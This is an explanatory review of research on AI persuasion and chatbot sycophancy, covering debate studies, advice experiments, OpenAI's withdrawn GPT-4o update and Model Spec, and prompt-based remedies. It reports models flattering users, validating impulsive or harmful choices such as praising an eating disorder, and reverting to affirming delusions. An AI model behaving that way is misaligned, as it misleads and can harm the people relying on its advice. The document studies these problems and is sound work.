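In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people debate GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, about a conspiracy theory they believed. The chatbot tailored its evidence to each person, and belief in the theory fell by about 20%. Participants chose the theory, and the most common choice was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which has little bearing on most people's lives today.

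Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) then tried the method on a subject with higher personal stakes. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, they recruited people in the US and UK who had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. Each participant described a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50. Participants then debated the theory for three rounds with Claude, which had instructions to weaken their belief, and rated their confidence again. A control group instead talked to Claude about their experiences with the fire department.

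The final sample had 554 people. Those who knew they were debating an AI lost 7.1 points of confidence on average, while the control group gained 0.8. The gap between the groups was 0.63 standard deviations, which Ballot and colleagues compare with an average of 0.40 for conventional corrections of health misinformation. Only 12% of the people who debated the AI ended below the midpoint of the scale, so most still leaned towards believing the theory.

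The Michigan study would probably have detected a fall this large. Among people who debated the AI, changes in confidence had a standard deviation of 16.7 points, so the average fall was about 0.42 standard deviations. That is more than twice the 0.18 that the Michigan study could reliably detect if the team challenged 241 people, and more than the 0.31 needed for a single dilemma.

People also shifted their views on economic policy. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 US adults talk to GPT-4.1 for three rounds about a belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits shrink national wealth. They instructed the chatbot to persuade participants of the economists' view while staying truthful. Among people who were not warned about the AI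 beforehand, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Of those who had agreed strongly at the start, 34.4% dropped the misconception completely.

Part of that fall may not be due to persuasion. The researchers selected people because they had just endorsed a misconception, and some would have answered differently if asked again a few minutes later. Every participant had a persuasive conversation, so the study has no comparison group for measuring this drift. Ballot did have a control group, and that group's confidence didn't fall at all.

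### How much the messenger matters

Atamer suggested that the Michigan participants discounted the AI's response. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested what happens when people have a specific reason to do so. Before the conversation, some of their participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favoured by the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added details about the possible political loyalties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump (for Democrats) or Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans).

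| | Fall in agreement (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 | |
| Light warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Heavy warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The margin of error for the heavy warning ran from 16% to 40%. Among people who had agreed strongly with the misconception, the heavy warning cut complete reversals from 34.4% to 22.1%. Both warnings significantly weakened persuasion compared with a general notice that AI models have biases which companies try to correct, so their partisan content mattered.

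The true reduction was probably somewhat larger than 28%. If agreement would have fallen by 0.30 points without any conversation, the chatbot's own effect was 0.90 points for people given no warning and 0.56 for those given the heavy warning. That is a reduction of 38%, so most of the effect remained.

These participants had read that the AI was biased against their party, and they still moved about three-quarters as far as everyone else, so discounting alone is a weak explanation for the Michigan result. It could have erased the effect of the Michigan challenge only if people there distrusted the AI much more without any such warning, or if the challenge was weak to begin with.

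Ballot and colleagues changed only who people thought they were debating. They told some participants that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, they added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. In both groups, Claude wrote the arguments following the same instructions, and a second step rewrote its messages in a more human style.

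Confidence fell by 12.9 points among people who thought they were debating a person, compared with 7.1 among those who knew it was an AI. People who knew also found their partner less neutral and felt more pressure on their freedom to decide. The researchers had expected people to be more open to an AI, because losing an argument to a machine should be less embarrassing.

Perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the difference. But participants rated it only after the debate, so they may have called their partner neutral because they had found the arguments convincing.

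Another problem is that the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the human-label group. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade, so removing them could have made the average fall in confidence look larger. If none of the 87 had changed their confidence, the average fall in the full group would have been about 8.8 points, only slightly more than the 7.1 in the AI-label group. The people removed had similar starting beliefs, ages and education to those who stayed, but these are weak indicators of how suspicious someone is.

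An earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues used almost the same method with a wider range of conspiracy theories and found no meaningful difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health topics, or have become warier of it in general, but nobody has tested either explanation directly.

People can also dislike AI advice and follow it anyway. In three investment experiments at City St George's, University of London, more than 1,250 participants preferred advice from a human but followed advice from an AI about as much. pressetext's *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt*, a German-language news report from November 2026, describes this as a negative attitude to AI alongside conscious dependence on it.

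A conference poster by Musso and Kappes (2023), also from the London university, describes two experiments that were probably the first two of the three. Participants said which kind of adviser they preferred, then played an investment game for real money with advice from either a human or an AI. The first experiment had 138 people and 32 rounds, and the second had 578 people and 26 rounds. The researchers measured how much people took the advice into account. If they split the 578 people evenly between the advisers, the second experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations, so it could have missed a small preference for following humans.

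An AI can even be the more persuasive adviser. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two invented index funds, one of which was strictly better. The share of people who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The study had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026).

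Human advisers whom the researchers paid to promote a fund were significantly less effective than the chatbot. This doesn't contradict Ballot's result, because the human advisers presumably made their own case, so the messages differed as well as the advisers. The chatbot was also just as influential when participants knew that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. A commercial motive apparently provoked less resistance than a hint of political hostility, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

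### Why it matters whether people can argue back

Participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study kept listening to the AI when they had reason to distrust it. The researchers had another language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative, and then which was more dismissive. People who had read the heavy warning wrote more and argued more than the others. There was little sign that they were more dismissive, although the comparison measured dismissiveness less reliably.

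Arguing may itself protect a belief. Tomaino and Jung (2026) use this idea to explain why, in the experiments cited earlier, a partner that identified itself as an AI persuaded people more than one presented as a person did. Suppose someone prefers to exercise in the morning, and their partner points out that evening exercise relieves stress. If they reply that it's easier to get motivated in the morning, they have found another reason for their own view, and each further reply adds another.

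When participants believed they were talking to an AI, they openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they see little reward in arguing with an AI they think can't be persuaded.

The researchers tested this by changing people's reasons to argue. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued more, and the AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank. The same happened when they asked participants to try to persuade their partner. Both results support the explanation, because the researchers made people argue more without changing the AI. Tomaino's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so the advantage could be small.

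The AI lost its advantage over human persuaders with a one-way message, but the message may still have persuaded people. If arguing protects people from a human persuader, removing the chance to argue should make the human more persuasive, which could let the human catch up with the AI.

The university doesn't say whether the Michigan participants could reply to the AI. If they could, they may have defended their choice and become more attached to it, which would help explain why their confidence held steady. If they couldn't, that explanation is weaker, because they had no chance to defend their choice in writing. They may still have objected silently, but the AI couldn't have answered those objections.

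A one-way format would also limit what the study shows about ordinary chatbots, which can respond to a user's particular reasons. The debates about COVID-19 and economic policy gave the AI three chances to do so.

Ballot and colleagues found little support for Tomaino's explanation. Their participants could also reply, but they were persuaded more by a partner labeled human, and they reported searching for flaws in the arguments about as much under either label. Self-reports may miss a difference that shows up in what people write. Ballot's participants were also defending their own theories, for which they had supplied evidence, and people may defend such beliefs against anyone, human or machine.

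### What a single message can do

A message can change people's minds even if they can't reply to it. Wu and colleagues measured how much in an experiment with 304 people. Each participant judged 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view. For each statement, they set a slider from 0 to 100 to show how likely it was to be true or how far they agreed. They then read one AI message and set the slider again. They could not leave the slider at 50, so they had to take a side.

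On factual claims, the AI always gave the correct answer, and the share of participants' judgments that matched it rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. On opinions, the AI argued for the participant's side half the time and against it the other half, and agreement with the AI rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. At least 30% of the opposing messages must therefore have led a participant to switch sides.

This is far more switching than in the Korean study of dilemmas by Ryu and colleagues, where participants rarely changed their choice. Some switches were probably small, since a person with no real opinion might move from 52 to 48. Still, the experiment shows that a single message can change opinions as well as factual beliefs. If the Michigan participants received only one message, that alone doesn't explain why their confidence held.

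The experiment also challenges the idea that agreement generally affects people more than disagreement. After adjustment for other factors, participants moved about 25 points further towards the AI's position when they thought it disagreed with them than when they thought it agreed. Much of this gap arises because the slider leaves less room to move after agreement than after disagreement. The estimate also combines facts with opinions. Even so, participants clearly responded to disagreement.

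Wu and colleagues also varied the detail and tone of the AI's messages. A sparse message had one source and one key fact, while a detailed one had at least two of each and at least two statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, or highly confident ("undoubtedly").

Detailed messages roughly doubled the odds that a participant would switch sides, and moved beliefs about 3.7 points further towards the AI. The effect of tone was less straightforward:

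| Tone of the message | Average movement towards the AI (points) | Switching sides, compared with a hedged tone |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | |
| Neutral | 15.6 | About twice the odds |
| Highly confident | 13.2 | No significant difference |

A highly confident message could therefore strengthen or weaken a conviction without causing significantly more reversals than a hedged one.

Some apparent resistance was misunderstanding. In 9.8% of trials, participants misread which side the AI was on. When they did, they moved away from its actual position 75% of the time, compared with 13% when they read it correctly. A polite, balanced challenge to someone's decision about a partner could easily be ambiguous too. If a few participants took such a challenge for support, they would raise the challenged group's average confidence and hide part of a real fall in confidence among the others.

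### When people have no answer of their own

People followed an AI most readily when they knew little about the question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them.

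The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that a language model would tend to make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong, but several stronger models often got most of the questions right. The experiments therefore show how people respond to bad advice but don't measure how often a chatbot gives it.

In four of the experiments, participants with access to the AI could ask for its answer but didn't have to. The table gives results from participants who had no financial stake in their answers.

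| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, first experiment | 36% | 6% |
| Declined to answer, repeat of the first experiment | 44% | 3% |
| Answered correctly, experiments combined | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Average confidence (0–100), one experiment | 29.6 | 75.9 |

Participants with the AI were right about a third as often as those without it, and two and a half times as confident. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports the rise in confidence alongside a drop from 44% to 3% in the share of people who declined to answer, but the two results come from different experiments. In the experiment that measured confidence, the share who declined fell from 17% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for a confidence rating encouraged people to guess, which would explain why fewer people declined in that experiment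 even without the AI.

A financial incentive helped a little. In the same experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked for the AI's answer on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without the incentive, and the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. People who had the same incentive but no AI got 33% right.

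The effect occurred even when people didn't ask for advice. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summaries that search engines show. With no money at stake, only 1% of answers were "I don't know" or blank, compared with 35% without the AI.

None of the five experiments recorded people's answers before they saw the AI's advice, so they don't show individuals changing their minds. But the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, which made the groups alike on average, and the group with the AI answered more questions and got fewer right. This shows that the advice displaced correct answers, about 18 for every 100 questions. Without the AI, participants would have known some of those answers and guessed the others.

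Marcoccia and colleagues point out that this is unusual. People normally move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate (a weight of advice of roughly 0.33), but here many people seem to have adopted the AI's answer outright.

A film quiz is a poor model for a choice about a relationship, though. Few people have a view about the colour of a cartoon turtle, and accepting a wrong answer has little consequence for them. Someone who has just decided to forgive a partner already has a view, and probably some reasons for it.

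### Which conditions seem to matter

Researchers tested some of these differences directly by varying one condition within an experiment. Others appear only in comparisons between studies, which also differ in their topics, participants and AI models.

| Difference | How strong the comparison is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact or opinion | Same experiment (Wu and colleagues) | People moved further on facts |
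| More or less evidence | Same experiment, at random (Wu and colleagues) | People moved further with more |
| Warning of political bias or none | Same experiment, at random (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | People moved less after a warning |
| Weak or strong first belief | Same experiment, but not at random (Wu and colleagues) | People with weak beliefs moved further |
| Dialogue or single message | Mostly inferred across studies | Unclear |
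| No answer yet or a choice already made | Inferred across studies | People seem easier to move before they choose |

Wu and colleagues found that participants moved 15.4 points towards the AI on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions. Two other differences may account for some of that gap. The AI was always right about the facts, while its comments on opinions gave only one side of a debate. Participants could also earn a bonus for accuracy on the factual claims, which gave them a reason to pay attention and defer. The 10.9-point shift is still substantial, so people don't hold firm on every question that lacks a correct answer.

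The opinions in that experiment were also strangers' claims about matters such as whether a policy is fair. An AI can support its side with sources and statistics, and messages that contained more of them were more persuasive. This fits the earlier suggestion that the Michigan challenge had little effect because it contained no new facts. But no experiment described here varied the amount of evidence in an interpersonal dilemma, so this is an inference from other topics.

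Dialogue and single messages are harder to compare. Tomaino and Jung used a one-way message to test whether an AI keeps its advantage over a person, not whether a conversation persuades people more than a message does. Comparing the other studies doesn't settle it either. Three rounds of debate lowered belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories by 7.1 points, while a single message moved people 10.9 points on opinions. The smaller change doesn't show that debate is less effective, because the conspiracy believers were much more committed to their view. They had chosen the theory themselves and supplied evidence for it, whereas many of Wu's participants were probably seeing a claim for the first time.

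In Wu's experiment, weak initial beliefs also shifted more than strong ones, on both facts and opinions. The researchers could not assign people to hold strong beliefs, so those who did may also have known more about the subject or been more stubborn in general. Another study, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026), followed people through repeated conversations with an AI and found that their convictions tended to stay close to where they had started. People who trusted AI more, were more agreeable, or were more extraverted were easier to persuade.

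People with strong beliefs can still change their minds, as the debates about conspiracy theories show, but in those debates the AI had a factual claim to rebut. The Michigan participants had already made a choice, and it was mainly about values. Either of these facts could have kept their confidence steady, and the existing studies can't separate the two effects.

Whether people decide before or after hearing from the chatbot may matter most for ordinary users. In the Michigan study, participants decided first. Someone who hasn't decided whether to forgive a partner and asks a chatbot is in some ways more like the people answering the film quiz. The Michigan result doesn't show how far a chatbot would sway that person.

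## Making chatbots less agreeable

A developer can make a chatbot's replies more critical, but this does little good if users dismiss the criticism or stop using the chatbot. The Michigan researchers concluded that more disagreement may not be enough. Participants whom the chatbot challenged were also less interested in using AI again.

A hypothetical example shows how much of an improvement can be lost. Suppose 100 people each describe a plan with a serious flaw, a chatbot points the flaw out to 20 of them, and a quarter of those 20, or five people, reconsider. The developer then changes the chatbot so that it would point out the flaw to 60 people. At the same rate, 15 should reconsider. But if half the users switch to a chatbot like the old one, only 40 people hear about the flaw and 10 reconsider. If the new chatbot's bluntness also makes its remaining users half as likely to reconsider,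 the total falls to about six, one more than before the change.

What the chatbot writes and what the user then does are therefore separate outcomes. Most tests of remedies measure only the first.

### How an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how a company can unintentionally make a chatbot too agreeable by paying attention to what users like. Most of the public detail comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed a shorter post that the programmer Simon Willison had criticized as "relatively thin".

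During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to each signal, but invented scores show how this can happen:

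| | Main signal | User feedback | Total if feedback counts for 10% | Total if feedback counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 6 | 4 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Flattering reply | 5 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one once user feedback counts for more than 20% of the weight. Suppose two changes each add 15% to the weight of feedback. A team that tested them separately would see the candid reply win both times, but with both in place, feedback would count for 30% and the flattering reply would win. Something similar may explain why OpenAI's changes "had looked beneficial individually" but produced a sycophantic model in combination.

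OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the responses of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and its release checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI decided to release the model despite the testers' unease because the other results were good.

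The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. It used thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it partly measured the same user approval that training had just begun to reward. A company relying on such a test could also reject a less sycophantic model because users liked it less.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained about the flattery, which some called "glazing". OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT to praise their hunger, and it did. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

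Users complained about a model that the test users had liked. In its shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That may be true, but the complaints came within days, which leaves little time for people to tire of flattery. People who complain in public may also differ from the larger number who press thumbs-up. Or users may have noticed the flattery because they remembered the earlier version. Similarly, participants in the Korean study by Ryu and colleagues tried several styles of chatbot and recognized that the flattering one was less objective.

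Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and to let some volunteers try new models early. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use would become a bigger part of its safety work.

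OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several default personalities. This would help someone who wants blunter advice, but a user who prefers agreement could choose a more agreeable personality.

### What OpenAI's guidance asks for in late 2026

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, so a written rule wasn't enough to prevent it.

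In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

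*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage of the spec closest to the Michigan problem. According to the passage, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they did not foresee, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. For example, if someone might regret sending an angry email, the model can raise that possibility. But it must not treat its guess about what the person will eventually want as a decision they have already made.

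Mowshowitz reads this as telling the AI to warn people when they are being foolish and then let them go ahead. He thinks the new Spec is close to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email example has this weakness as a guide to relationship advice. Most people would agree that it's wise to wait until morning, but they don't agree on whether to forgive an unfaithful partner.

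The Spec also describes how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave rather than how it behaves today. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported that its chatbot behaved sycophantically in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It described these two subjects as exceptions. A developer that looked only at the average across all subjects could therefore miss sycophancy in the kind of advice the Michigan team studied.

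### Instructions that change the reply

Retraining a model is expensive, so developers often try adding an instruction first, as OpenAI did on the Sunday night before it restored the old GPT-4o. The Stanford researchers found that even telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so an opening that expresses doubt probably makes an objection more likely to follow. The researchers did not report the size of the improvement or any test of the phrase on users.

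*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, compared a simple instruction with elaborate ones that had the model reason through a series of steps. The simple instruction only banned flattery and agreement with false or unfounded claims. It worked better in seven of eight model variants, and the average sycophancy score was 1.16, compared with 1.42 for the elaborate instructions. The simple instruction reduced the severity of sycophancy by 60.9% in "egotistical validation", the category where the models were most vulnerable.

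Models challenged users about equally often under simple and elaborate instructions, so counting challenges would not have revealed the difference between them. The audit's explanation is that longer reasoning gives a model more room to justify siding with the user. One smaller model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, did better with the elaborate instructions, so simple instructions aren't always better.

A general instruction may also not be enough when the user has lost touch with reality. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested models on simulated users with delusional beliefs. Only one approach significantly reduced replies that confirmed a delusion. It had the model explicitly assess whether the user was delusional and also gave it guidance on how to respond. A model that mistakes a delusion for an ordinary opinion may not challenge it.

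Instructions with the same purpose can produce very different conversations. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) used two of them as baselines. The gentler one is to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, and to "gently point that out" if something seems wrong. The more assertive one is to put truthfulness and "useful disagreement" ahead of the user's approval, to say clearly when the user is wrong, and not to give way merely because the user objects. A test that scored only the accuracy of the replies could favour the assertive instruction, even if it led more users to stop reading.

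The timing of an instruction may also matter. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) interrupted conversations between language models and simulated users who made delusional claims. Telling the model to "be honest" at the fourth turn produced clear objections, as did asking it to assess its own replies. In every case the models went back to affirming the claims within a few turns, although they criticized the same claims correctly when shown them outside the conversation. Luthra suspects that a model's earlier approval leads it to keep approving, but has not tested this. The experiments were small and mostly used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. If the pattern holds more widely, a user who asks for honesty halfway through a long conversation may change the chatbot's replies only briefly.

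Another remedy is to turn the user's statements into questions. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that this made models less sycophantic and that a two-step version reduced sycophancy the most. Models appear to agree more when a user seems more committed to a position, and a question shows less commitment than a statement. A developer can instruct the model to do the rewriting, or users can do it themselves by asking "Should I invite my brother?" instead of saying they won't invite him.

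Hiding the user's side from a chatbot has an advantage over a general instruction to disagree. A chatbot that can't tell which way the user leans can't tilt its answer in that direction, so if it supports the user's choice, its support is better evidence than a flattering chatbot's would be. However, the user's description of the quarrel may still reveal which side they are on.

In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, restricting the chatbot to true statements made false certainty less common but did not eliminate it, because a chatbot can mislead someone by choosing which true facts to mention.

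### What users do with a less agreeable reply

The researchers scored models' replies or used programs to simulate users, so none of these results shows how real people respond, including whether they get annoyed and switch to another chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the best evidence that a developer can cut some flattery without losing users. People in it liked the ordinary chatbot slightly better than the more sycophantic one. But the experiment doesn't show that users would accept less flattery than they get now, and participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* were less satisfied with an objective chatbot.

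A developer who wants a less agreeable chatbot could have it ask people questions rather than contradict them. The neutral chatbot in the Korean study did this, and participants came to find the questions useful. But it also differed from the sycophantic versions in other ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of the questions. A fair test would have the same chatbot make the same point as a question to some people and as a statement to others.

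A chatbot could also describe how the other person in a conflict might see it. The challenging chatbot in the Stanford live chats did this more than the agreeing one, and its users were more willing to make amends. But it also told them they were in the wrong, and nobody has tested the two features separately. Describing the other side seems promising because it can add something the user hasn't considered without telling them what to do. But the chatbot can only guess at the other person's view, while the user could hear it by asking them directly. Myra Cheng, who led the Stanford study, advises people not to use AI as a substitute for other people in these matters for now.

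Presenting reasons on both sides has been tested more directly. In the experiment by Stanley and colleagues, reading reasons for both options apparently changed few minds, but those reasons were fixed, while a chatbot can respond to what a particular person has said. In the Korean study, a chatbot that analysed both options raised confidence about half as much as the sycophantic versions did, but participants rarely changed their choice. Balanced reasons may therefore work better for avoiding false confidence than for reversing decisions.

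### Choices that belong to the user

Even if a chatbot could talk people out of their choices, a serious objection to letting it try is that no one can show some of those choices to be mistakes. Someone who forgives an unfaithful partner, for example, has to live with the decision and knows things about the partner that they never told the chatbot. The number of users makes this more worrying. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, so a chatbot that consistently gave the same advice about infidelity could push many couples in the same direction.

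This objection is strongest against a chatbot that keeps arguing after the user has answered, or a developer who counts every changed mind as a success. It is much weaker against a chatbot that mentions an overlooked consequence once, because the user can consider it and still choose either way.

A chatbot that agrees can also influence people by making them surer of their choice. Even the passive chatbot in the Korean study, which gave no verdict, had this effect. A developer who cares about users' autonomy therefore can't protect it by having the chatbot approve of everything.

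Many of these choices also affect someone else. A person may be entitled to decide alone whether to forgive a partner, but reading the partner's private messages invades their privacy, and the partner isn't there to object. The value of care in OpenAI's Spec includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, so a chatbot has good reason to mention the absent person's interests, even when the user would prefer not to hear about them.

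OpenAI's approach of helping users reflect while leaving the decision to them seems sensible, but it depends on guessing what someone would think after reflection. That guess is fairly safe for an angry email. For a breakup, the chatbot would be predicting regret after hearing only one side of the story, and it could end up steering the user. Developers could check for this by describing the same relationship to the chatbot twice, once as a user who plans to leave and once as a user who plans to stay. The chatbot should give each user the main reasons for the opposite choice, with equal force. Developers should not aim to lower users' confidence, because a user can consider those reasons and keep their choice without the chatbot having failed.
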